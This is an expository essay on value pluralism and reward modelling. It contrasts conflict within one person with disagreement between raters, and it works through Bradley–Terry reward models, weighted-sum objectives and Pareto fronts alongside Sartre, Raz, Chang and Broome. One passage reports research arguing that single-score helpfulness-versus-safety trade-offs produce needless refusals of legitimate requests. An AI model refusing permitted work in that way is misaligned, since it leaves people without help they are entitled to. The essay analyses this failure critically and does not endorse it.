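# Value conflict within one person and preference differences between people in reward models for AI

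## Two meanings of pluralism, and how a reward model learns from comparisons

Value pluralism is the philosophical claim that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. If it is true, a person can face a choice in which her own values conflict and no common measure can resolve the conflict. In AI research, "pluralism" mostly means that different people want different things from an AI system and that the system should represent all of them. Both ideas matter for reward models, which developers train on human judgments to score AI answers. Developers then use these scores to train the language model that the public uses.

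Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that a firm abroad has offered her a job she has wanted for years, and that her father, who lives nearby, is getting old. She asks whether to go. The assistant writes two answers, A urging her to take the job and B urging her to stay near her father. The developer shows both to a hundred raters, the people who compare or score AI answers (often called annotators in research papers). Fifty pick A and fifty pick B.

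Two very different crowds could produce that result. In one, the conflict is between people. Fifty are sure that a grown child should not give up her career for a parent, and the other fifty are just as sure that she should. In the other, the conflict is within each person. All hundred feel the pull of both the job and the father, and each picks a side because the form requires a choice. Real crowds presumably contain some of both, but raters can also disagree for other reasons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity and subjective interpretation alongside value pluralism as sources of disagreement. Here, some raters may picture a frail father and others a healthy one.

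Philosophers have long discussed people torn between their own values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. On Wang's reading, the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be.

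### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that made reward models common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer.

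The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred. With a lead of one point, the higher-scoring answer's probability is about 73 percent, and with a lead of three points it is about 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores does not change the probability, and a score on its own does not measure how good an answer is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement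 device".

In practice, developers build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it turns the user's message and one answer into a single score, r. For each comparison they compute the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when the rejected answer scores higher. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

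What this does to a divided vote takes a few lines of algebra. Let q be the share of raters who choose A, and let d = r(A) − r(B). The average loss on the pair is

L(d) = −q log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − sigmoid(d)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = q, which means d = log(q / (1 − q)). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the same result in words: training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the human win rates. If seventy raters in a hundred choose A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85. If fifty choose A, the best-fitting lead is zero, and the job abroad and the ageing father get the same score. A real network shares its parameters across many thousands of prompts, so it only approaches these values. A crowd of sure raters who split evenly and a crowd of torn raters both have q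 = 0.5, so both lead to a difference of zero.

The formula gives only percentages and does not specify why verdicts split, but the usual interpretation is that the split is noise. Lambert describes the observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of the underlying strengths, which assumes that one true relation holds between the answers and that the verdicts vary around it. In a closely related model, Boltzmann rationality, whatever utility does not explain in a person's choices also counts as imprecision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the probability of a choice in this model as proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is zero for a person who chooses at random and infinite for one who always picks the best option. With two options and β fixed at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

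Neither crowd in the example fits that picture well. The sure raters show no imprecision, since each would presumably give the same verdict next week. The torn raters do waver, but because two weighty considerations oppose each other. Two restaurant tips that differ only by a comma would also split the raters evenly and end up with a score difference of zero.

Giving each answer a single score also gives the whole crowd a single ranking. Suppose we add an answer C, which suggests asking the firm to hold the job for a year, and the fifty raters who favour staying all rank the answers B, C, A. Of the fifty who favour going, 23 rank them C, A, B and 27 rank them A, C, B. Each rater is consistent, but A and B split 50/50, B and C split 50/50, and C beats A by 73 to 27. No three scores can reproduce those figures, because if A and B have equal scores, and so do B and C, then A and C must too.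 If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores put C about 0.31 above B and B about 0.31 above A. The model then predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, although they split evenly. A 50/50 split therefore gives two answers equal scores when that pair is fitted alone, but other comparisons can change those scores.

Some of the information is lost before anyone applies the formula. Lambert describes collection forms with a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and others with eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce these graded responses to a binary signal for training, which records a slight preference for B the same way as a strong one. They lose more information if they first take a majority vote on each pair, because a 51–49 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous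 vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that when training uses aggregated labels, language models earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the raters agreed.

Developers then train the language model itself, usually with a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r / λ) and rescales. If A and B have equal scores, their ratio stays the same, so a language model that began by recommending the job four times as often as staying will go on doing so, even if raters were evenly split. Small accidental differences in score can matter a great deal. Lambert mentions that RLHF is prone to length bias, and if answer B happened to gain 0.3 points for being longer, then with λ at 0.1 the optimum would favour it by a factor of about twenty over the starting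 ratio. The daughter may then get firm advice to stay only because that answer was longer.

### Conflicting values and differing preferences

Much of the technical literature uses "preference" and "value" interchangeably, but the two need to be distinguished here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a preference as only an ordering of two options, which can be interpreted as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgment with everything considered. They call the concept thin because it carries no information beyond "better". Values are richer evaluative concepts, such as beauty or health, that both describe and appraise things, and people construct their preferences from them. For example, a preference for answer A might be supported or opposed by values such as ambition and loyalty to a parent. Lambert points out that "value" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is a numerical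 estimate of future reward.

Completeness is the assumption that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is a standard axiom of decision theory, and a reward model satisfies it automatically because it gives each option a single score, and one of any two scores is higher or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people do not always satisfy it. In their example, which is similar to the daughter's, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal, which a single score for each option cannot represent.

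The first meaning of pluralism concerns the values themselves. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, states it in a strong form. On this view, when someone weighs career against family, "there is no right weighting to know". A monist, who believes that a single value such as happiness explains the worth of everything else, would disagree. On the monist's view, the daughter should forecast which choice will bring more happiness.

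The second meaning is that people differ from one another, and that a system serving all of them should reflect how they differ. The two claims are logically independent. If everyone held the same two values and was torn between them in the same way, the philosophers would be right, but an engineer would have no differences to model. The engineer would have a lot to model in a society where half the people cared only about career and half only about family, even though no one there would be torn.

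Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set much of the technical field's vocabulary in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, where they use pluralism in its second meaning. They note that people vary widely in their goals and values, and they call a system pluralistic if it is "capable of representing a diverse set of human values and perspectives". They argue that RLHF fits an average preference and so treats variation among people as noise. They distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. One presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, one can adopt a given perspective on request, and one gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

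Their treatment of individuals is clearest in what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark. Each juror is a function that assigns one number to a question and an answer, and a welfare function combines the jurors' numbers into a total. A parameter in the welfare function sets how much weight the worst-off juror receives, so the designer has to decide openly how to treat disagreement between jurors. The benchmark does not represent conflict within a juror. It treats a torn rater as someone who has already decided, perhaps by giving two answers equal numbers.

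Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves something out. They cite Berlin and another pluralist, Joseph Raz, in a passage on pluralism as a social ideal, and suggest that their framework could serve other notions of pluralism too. They also propose benchmarks that report several objectives separately, which comes closer to the philosophers' concern, although the objectives are measures of a model's performance. They concede that many value pluralists deny that values can be traded off, and that benchmarks requiring a model to make different trade-offs between objectives "(and most of machine learning)" are incompatible with that view. They say the jury also assumes commensurability, meaning a common measure.

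The experiments in the roadmap also test for differences between people. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after alignment training with human answers to an international opinion survey and a personality questionnaire. Training moved the models further from the distribution of human answers in nearly every case, though one of the GPT-3 comparisons went the other way. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, on a measure where zero means identical distributions. Sorensen and colleagues call the results initial support for their hypothesis. Even a perfect match would show only that the model reproduced the spread of answers across a country, not that it captured any conflict within each respondent.

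*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single score with a distribution over reward functions to keep conflicting viewpoints separate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the field as an attempt to model "value pluralism itself", but then describes a varied population of users. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explicitly moves from conflict within one person to differences between people. It borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Chang developed the idea for an individual weighing options, and the 2021 paper reinterprets it for a setting with several stakeholders, where the weighing becomes political.

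In a conference talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) reported on her review of work under labels such as collective, democratic and pluralistic alignment. She found that many of these projects are "not at all rooted in any theoretical understanding of value pluralism", and warned of "pluralistic washing", in which developers gather some assorted perspectives and leave the deep questions alone. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) worries that such gestures could hide an approach that remains monist. Her criticism extends beyond the distinction between conflict within one person and disagreement between people. She wants developers to justify which values they measure, how they aggregate them and who may decide. The talk was short and gave no counts, so her finding is an expert's judgment of the literature and does not show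 how many projects have the fault.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent relied on maximizing a utility function, openly or implicitly. The last figure partly reflects how they selected the papers, since all of them cite at least one of four works that helped to establish RLHF, and RLHF maximizes a score by design. When they tried to sort the papers into monist and pluralist ones, their annotators agreed only 54 percent of the time. Their definition of pluralism may be part of the difficulty. It first describes pluralism as the view that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves, and in the next sentence as the recognition that values vary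 from one society to another.

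## When one person's values conflict

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) says that the student whose story Wang retells was one of his pupils. The young man wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His mother lived alone with him and had no other comfort. She was on bad terms with his father, who leaned towards collaborating with the Germans. The student would certainly help her if he stayed, but he might achieve nothing if he left to join the Free French, because he could get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way to England or reach England and spend the war filling in forms.

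Sartre found no rule that settled the matter, and he told the student, "You are free, therefore choose". The Christian command to love one's neighbour leaves open whether the mother or the fellow patriot has the stronger claim. Kant's principle that people are ends and never means doesn't help either, since the student would risk using his mother as a means if he went, and the soldiers fighting on his behalf if he stayed. The student thought of following his stronger feeling, but Sartre objected that he could measure his love for his mother only by what he did for her, so the feeling could not guide him before he acted.

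Later philosophers have used the case to ask a more technical question, which is how two options like these compare in value.

### Several values, no common unit, no ranking

Discussions of such cases often conflate three claims: that there are several basic values, that these values share no unit of measurement, and that some options are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

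Nearly everyone accepts that friendship, knowledge and pleasure are all worth having. Pluralists and monists disagree about whether these things are good only because they contribute to one further value, such as well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that if "well-being" is only a name for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, then a theory that recognises no other value is not really monist. The entry also separates this dispute from political pluralism, a view about how far governments may restrict people who act on their own values. Political pluralism is often called "value pluralism" too, but one can defend toleration without believing that there is more than one fundamental value.

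The modern debate about a common unit of value goes back to Isaiah Berlin. According to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" suggested that the conflict between different kinds of liberty might be a clash between absolute and incommensurable values. The word "incommensurable" has since come to cover what Chang (2013) calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas" in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Bernard Williams distinguished four possible meanings of the claim that values are incommensurable. The mildest is that no single currency measures all values, and the most extreme is that no conflict of values has a rational solution.

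One can accept the mild claim but reject the extreme one. Williams thought that people weigh different kinds of considerations all the time without a common measure. He called the assumption that they need one "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". For instance, a town council can weigh the beauty of a bridge against its cost without treating beauty as a kind of money.

Suppose ambition and loyalty to a parent are both basic values, and no unit measures both. The daughter with the job offer could still have an easy choice. If the new job were the same as her present one with a slightly grander title, and her father had just had a stroke and had nobody else, she should clearly stay. If it were the job she had wanted for years, and going meant missing one Sunday lunch with him, she should clearly go. Options can therefore be ranked even when the values they realise have no common unit,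 because a huge gain in one value can matter more than a trivial gain in another.

Ruth Chang makes the same point about justice and mercy. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes her example, in which a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. For reward models, the post argues that developers should ask people which whole answer they prefer "with respect to benefiting humanity", instead of scoring helpfulness and harmfulness separately and then combining the scores. A commenter replied that nobody has direct access to that goal.

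The phrase "with respect to" matters in both examples because it is unclear what it means to call one thing better than another without saying in what respect. Chang calls this respect the covering consideration. The daughter's job may be better than staying with respect to income, but the two may still be unranked with respect to her life as a whole.

Unranked options may not require several values, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports a suggestion by Chang, based on John Stuart Mill's higher and lower pleasures, that a single value might differ in quality as well as in quantity. Two instances of it might then be impossible to rank. One can reasonably ask whether Mill still counts as a monist on that reading. It is less clear whether pluralism entails the lack of a common unit. Many writers assume it does, but someone could believe that two values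 are both basic and that a certain amount of one always makes up for a certain amount of the other.

### The small-improvement test

A person who cannot choose between two options may find them equally good. To show that the options are unranked, one has to rule this out, and Joseph Raz proposed a test for doing so in 1986. He calls two valuable options "incommensurable" if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one but not better than the other. Others apply the term to values rather than options.

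Applied to Sartre's student, the test begins with the judgment that neither leaving nor staying is better than the other. If a friend could spare him one night of waiting in the Spanish camp and nothing else changed, leaving would certainly be better than it was before. But it seems wrong to think that one night in a camp could settle whether he should leave his mother, so the improved version of leaving would still not be better than staying.

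But if leaving and staying had been equal, the improvement would have settled the choice, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. So they were not equal. Since neither was better, none of the three familiar relations of better, worse and equal seems to hold between them.

Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument and gave it a general form. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, all with respect to the same considerations, then A is not better than, worse than or equal to B. Giving each option a single score cannot reproduce these judgments. If A and B had equal scores, any improvement to A would put it ahead of B, and if their scores differed, one would already be better than the other.

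The test separates torn raters from indifferent ones. If we add a free dessert to one of the two restaurant tips that differ only by a comma, everybody will prefer that tip. An extra fifty pounds a year on the daughter's salary would probably leave her as torn as before.

Raz's own example was a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The decision theorist R. Duncan Luce had published an earlier version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. Luce's version concerns gaps in a person's preferences, which violate completeness, whereas Raz's concerns which option is in fact better. A person could fail to prefer either of two options even though one of them was better.

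The improvement has to be small. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), the philosopher John Broome arranges the possible versions of leaving along a line. At the top, the journey is easy and the student is likely to do a great deal for the liberation of France, so leaving is definitely better than staying. At the bottom, the journey is very dangerous and likely to fail, so staying is definitely better. In between is a zone where neither is definitely better, and one night less in the camp moves the student only a short way along the line.

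The dispute is about what is true inside that zone. The test relies on the judgment that the improved version of leaving is not better than staying, but a critic can reply that we are only entitled to say it is unsettled or unknown whether it is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this objection and concludes that the test cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is indeterminate because "better" is vague. Chang agrees that the test alone is compatible with vagueness.

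### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Raz accepted the result and concluded that the student's options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. This conclusion rests mainly on the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare in value, just as "longer", "shorter" and "equally long" are for length. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). If the thesis is true and none of the three relations holds, the options cannot be compared.

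Raz also argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. People are typically indignant when offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. He thought this indignation partly expresses a judgment that companionship and money are incommensurable, and that someone who did not share this judgment would be incapable of companionship. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang objects that this view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

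A more general objection is that incomparability would rule out rational choice. Chang holds that choosing an option is justified by how it compares with the alternatives. On this view, if the student's options do not compare at all, no choice of his could be rational, although he seems to have excellent reasons on both sides. Defenders of incomparability can appeal to a weaker standard, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization. It permits choosing any option as long as no alternative is better. Raz similarly argued that strong reasons for each option are enough to justify taking either.

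Chang's own solution is to reject the Trichotomy Thesis and add a fourth relation, parity, for options that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes such options as qualitatively different and yet "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Her main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, because he is worse. Chang then assumes that between two very different things, a small difference in one dimension cannot turn comparability into incomparability. If so, each sculptor in the line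 is comparable with Mozart if the next one is, and therefore Michelangelo is too.

We can apply the same reasoning to the student by making the journey to England a little more dangerous at each step until staying is clearly better. If the reasoning is sound, it also counts against Raz, because it shows that the original options were comparable.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as the ancient paradox of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but repeating this seemingly harmless step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Chang anticipated trouble from vagueness, but Elson argues that her defence deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. Chang's assumption about small differences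 therefore needs more support than its plausibility at each step.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, another philosopher, explains parity differently. For him, one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Two people can therefore rank the same pair in opposite ways without either being mistaken. A disagreement between raters could then have the same source as a single rater's hesitation.

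Broome thinks nothing new is needed, because "better" is vague in much the same way as "bald". Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. He explains vagueness through "sharpenings", the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Leaving is better for the student on some sharpenings of "better" and staying is better on others, so neither option is definitely better. A slight improvement to leaving changes the result on only a few sharpenings, which would explain why it does not decide the matter. The account also adds few assumptions, since everyone already accepts that ordinary words are vague.

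Broome used to rely on a stronger argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. The principle holds that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. This implies that options can never be definitely unranked. A counterexample from Elson has convinced Broome that the principle is not always true. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large, and it is not.

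His best argument now is a puzzle about two choices on successive days. On the first day, the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the second day that route has closed. He could still stay, but he leaves by a more dangerous route. He has ended up leaving by a worse route than he could have taken the day before. If staying were definitely unranked against both routes, each choice would be permissible, and it would be hard to explain where he went wrong.

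Vagueness offers an explanation. On any sharpening of "better", if the safe route is not better than staying, then staying is at least as good as the safe route and therefore better than the dangerous one. So on every sharpening, either the safe route is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous route. It is therefore definitely true that the student went wrong at least once, although neither choice was definitely wrong by itself. Broome does not conclude that staying on the first day commits the student to staying on the second, since by then the student may reasonably want to correct a choice he regrets.

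Opponents can resist this argument. Chang thinks people may settle such choices by committing themselves, which would give the student a new reason to stay on the second day. Broome points out, however, that many people drift into a decision without any commitment. Opponents could also accept that the student did nothing wrong on either day but came out badly, an answer Broome once gave.

Chang's main objection to vagueness is that it leaves out what she calls a "resolutional remainder", a question that can remain after we stipulate an answer. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that "bald" applies to him, and she thinks this resolves the question. But if the student stipulated that "better" applies to leaving, he would still have to work out whether to leave. In *Human in the Loop!* she adds that a person facing uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy may always flip a coin,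 as far as the options themselves are concerned, but that it is never permissible to choose between options on a par this way. A defender of vagueness could reply that a stipulation does not reveal whether the man is really bald either. Perhaps the leftover question seems more serious in the student's case only because so much depends on it.

The remaining explanation is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the student cannot tell which. Philosophers call this epistemicism, and it fits the test result, because ignorance would produce the same reaction. Someone who lifts two boxes of nearly the same weight may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a coin is added to one of them, but would not conclude that the boxes have no weights. An epistemicist can explain the student's reaction to one night less in the camp in the same way. The view is also consistent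 with the principle that, of any two things, one is always at least as good as the other, which some philosophers consider part of the logic of comparison.

The objection is that the student does not seem to lack information. Andersson and Herlitz argue, much as Wang did, that he could study the alternatives and ask friends or experts and still not find out whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". An epistemicist can reply that such inquiries uncover facts about consequences, whereas the student is ignorant of a fact about value. This reply makes the view hard to refute, but it does not explain how anyone could discover that fact.

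None of the four explanations is generally accepted. All four imply that a person who would pick either option does not necessarily consider them equally good, which matters for any dataset of forced choices.

### Regret after the right choice

Williams and the philosopher Michael Stocker defended pluralism with an argument about regret, which applies even when a person can rank her options. Suppose the daughter is right to stay near her father. She may still regret giving up the job, and her regret seems reasonable. It would be puzzling if the two options differed only in how much of the same value they contained, because someone who takes ten pounds instead of five has no reason to miss the five. Stocker argued that if monism is true, "the better option lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser". The job must therefore have offered something that her father's company does not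 replace.

Thomas Hurka replied on behalf of monists that a choice involving only one value can still leave something to regret if that value comes in different instances. Suppose that someone can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten units to another. A monist about pleasure will choose the ten but can regret the first person's loss. Similarly, if well-being is the only basic value, one option may contribute to it through knowledge and another through pleasure. A person who chooses the knowledge can regret the lost pleasure. The daughter's case fits this pattern, since the happiness she would have found in the job differs from the happiness of being near her father.

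The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism identifies a limit to this reply. If only the total amount of pleasure matters morally, giving the larger amount leaves no moral loss. Someone who cares about the first person can be sorry for her, but this is not the moral regret that Williams and Stocker had in mind. The entry calls this an impasse. Hurka has explained how a monist can have rational regrets, so regret alone does not establish pluralism. The argument has force only for someone who already thinks the daughter's loss, or the student's, is a moral one.

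Regret is even weaker evidence that options are unranked. James Griffin warned that people mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. You may clearly prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate. An agonising choice does not always involve different values, either. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. The choice is terrible even though her obligations to the children may be equally strong and arise from the same consideration.

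Monists also argue that their theory is simpler and explains more, since a list of separate values doesn't explain what makes each one a value. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles is not better if there really are several values.

One version of monism, close to the assumption behind preference data, holds that whatever a person desires is valuable because she desires it. A hot bath, a doughnut and a piece of knowledge need have nothing else in common, and if she cannot choose between the bath and the doughnut, that is a fact about her desires. But people sometimes desire things that are bad for them, or desire things by mistake. Griffin therefore counted only informed desires. He admitted the danger that such a theory becomes plausible only by ceasing to be about desire, since the qualities of the things desired then largely determine what is valuable. If those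 qualities determine which desires count, desire is no longer the only source of value, and the theory may be pluralist.

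## Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and sets of weightings

A developer who wants to represent conflicts of value can score each answer separately on each value instead of giving it a single score. She then needs a rule for choosing between answers based on these scores, and some rules can't represent a person who is torn.

For the daughter with the job offer, suppose that going scores 8 for work and 3 for family, while staying scores 4 for work and 7 for family. The numbers are made up, and using any numbers here assumes that one can measure how well an option serves each value, which some pluralists would dispute. It doesn't assume a common unit, because nothing yet fixes how many points of family make up for a point of work.

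One rule for choosing between options is to fix a weight for each value and add up the weighted scores. Another is to keep every option that no alternative beats on every value. A third is to allow a range of weightings, and to prefer one option to another only if it scores higher under every weighting in the range.

### One fixed weight

Let w be the weight on work, between 0 and 1, so that family gets 1 − w. The totals are

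going: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

staying: 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w.

Going scores higher if w is above 0.5, staying scores higher if it is below, and both score 5.5 if it is exactly 0.5. The weight works as an exchange rate between work and family. At 0.5, one point of work makes up for one point of family, and at 0.6 it makes up for one and a half.

In a multi-objective reward model, a developer trains one function to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmlessness, then combines the scores as a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. Writing the code would be helpful and refusing would be safe, at least for a system that does not know who is asking, so the weights largely determine which response scores higher. They argue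 that compressing such a conflict into one number often leads to needless refusals or unsafe compliance.

Engineers outside language modeling also tune weighted sums. In Wang's example, a self-driving car's planning software adds weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in lane and energy use, and engineers tune the weights by running test scenarios. Nobody claims that the resulting weights express a defensible ethical judgment.

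The weights are also hard to interpret because the scores they multiply can have different scales. In a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that raters prefer one to the other, so the scale depends on how consistently raters choose. If they nearly always agree on which of two answers is safer but often disagree on which is more helpful, the safety scores will lie further apart. Safety will then influence the total more than helpfulness does, even when both weights are 0.5 and nobody has judged safety to be more important.

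The larger difficulty is that a weighted sum fails the small-improvement test. Suppose the firm raises the salary a little, and going's work score rises from 8 to 8.4. With w at 0.5, going now totals 5.7 against 5.5 for staying. By the weighted sum, she should go, but the daughter would say the raise does not settle her choice. Changing w does not help, because each option still gets a single score, and single scores cannot represent a person who is torn. Wang makes the more general point that if a single total can solve a decision problem, the problem was by definition not a hard choice.

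Fixed weights also allow a large enough gain on one value to make up for any loss on another. A job so demanding that the daughter would never see her father again might have a family score of 0. At equal weights, it would still beat staying once its work score passed 11. Bao and colleagues object to this in the case of safety, where a high score on one dimension can "numerically mask a critical violation in another". A defender could reply that the scores are at fault, since a catastrophic violation should receive a very large negative number. That works if the developer has foreseen how large the gains on other values can become.

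Weighted sums have a further limitation, which doesn't depend on anyone being torn. An answer can lose at every weight even when no other answer beats it on both scores. Suppose answer C, which suggests asking the firm to hold the job for a year, scores 5.5 for work and 5 for family. Going is worse than C for family, and staying is worse than C for work, so neither beats it on both. But C totals 5 + 0.5w, which reaches 5.5 only when w is 1, where going totals 8. The better of going and staying always totals at least 5.5, so C loses at every weight.

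On a graph with work on one axis and family on the other, C lies inside the straight line that joins going and staying. A frontier that bends inward like this is non-convex, and no choice of weights will select the options in the bend. A developer who tries many weights may therefore believe she has seen every reasonable compromise when she has missed some.

One can defend the omission because tossing a coin between going and staying would give the daughter expected scores of 6 for work and 5 for family, which is at least as good as C on both values and better on one. A language model that answers thousands of similar questions could mix its answers in this way. The defence is weaker for a person who makes the choice only once and may prefer a modest compromise to an even chance of either extreme.

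### The Pareto front

A developer can avoid weights by discarding only the options that another option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Going, staying and C are all on it. A version of the job with the same family score as going and a work score of 7 is not, because going dominates it.

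Wang describes a liver transplant study that uses the method well. Sharing donated organs over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance, but it lengthens transport and puts the organs at more risk. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies with historical data from the US transplant registry. For each policy they recorded total deaths, inequality of access between regions, the distance organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted the policies that no other policy dominated, and left the choice among those to transplant policymakers.

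The Pareto front doesn't show how the options on it compare, and Wang argues that this makes it useless for detecting hard choices. Someone choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges cannot gain oranges without losing apples, so both bundles are on the front. They are on it whether she is indifferent between them, clearly prefers one, or cannot rank them. Wang's most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other if having cake counts as an objective, yet nobody would find the choice difficult.

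As a milder example, suppose the daughter's firm let her work from her father's town most of the week, so that going scored 8 for work and 6.9 for family. Staying, which scores 4 for work and 7 for family, would still be on the Pareto front because its family score is 0.1 higher, but almost anyone in her position would go.

This argument also applies to attempts to detect value conflicts automatically. One signal that Bao and colleagues propose is disagreement between reward models for separate objectives, for example when the helpfulness model ranks a set of answers in nearly the opposite order to the safety model. This signal would flag the job with a family score of 6.9 as readily as the original one, so a developer would still need to find out which flagged cases are hard.

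Wang grants that engineers use the Pareto front only to eliminate bad options, and then choose among the rest by some further step. He objects that this step is usually a weighted sum, which also fails to distinguish being torn between options from being indifferent between them.

The front passes half of the small-improvement test. Going with the raise dominates going without it but does not dominate staying, so the raise leaves the daughter's choice open, as it should. But a raise of any size would also leave it open. Going has a family score of 3 and staying has 7, so staying would remain on the front whether going had a work score of 11 or 1,000, although real people stop being torn well before the score reaches 1,000.

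### A range of weights

Suppose the daughter thinks any weight on work from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, and none seems to her more correct than the others. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher total at every weight in the range. The table shows the totals for weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Option (work, family) | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying (4, 7) | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
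| Going (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Going with a small raise (8.4, 3) | 5.16 | 5.7 | 6.24 |
| Going with a much better job (11, 3) | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Holding the job for a year (5.5, 5) | 5.2 | 5.25 | 5.3 |

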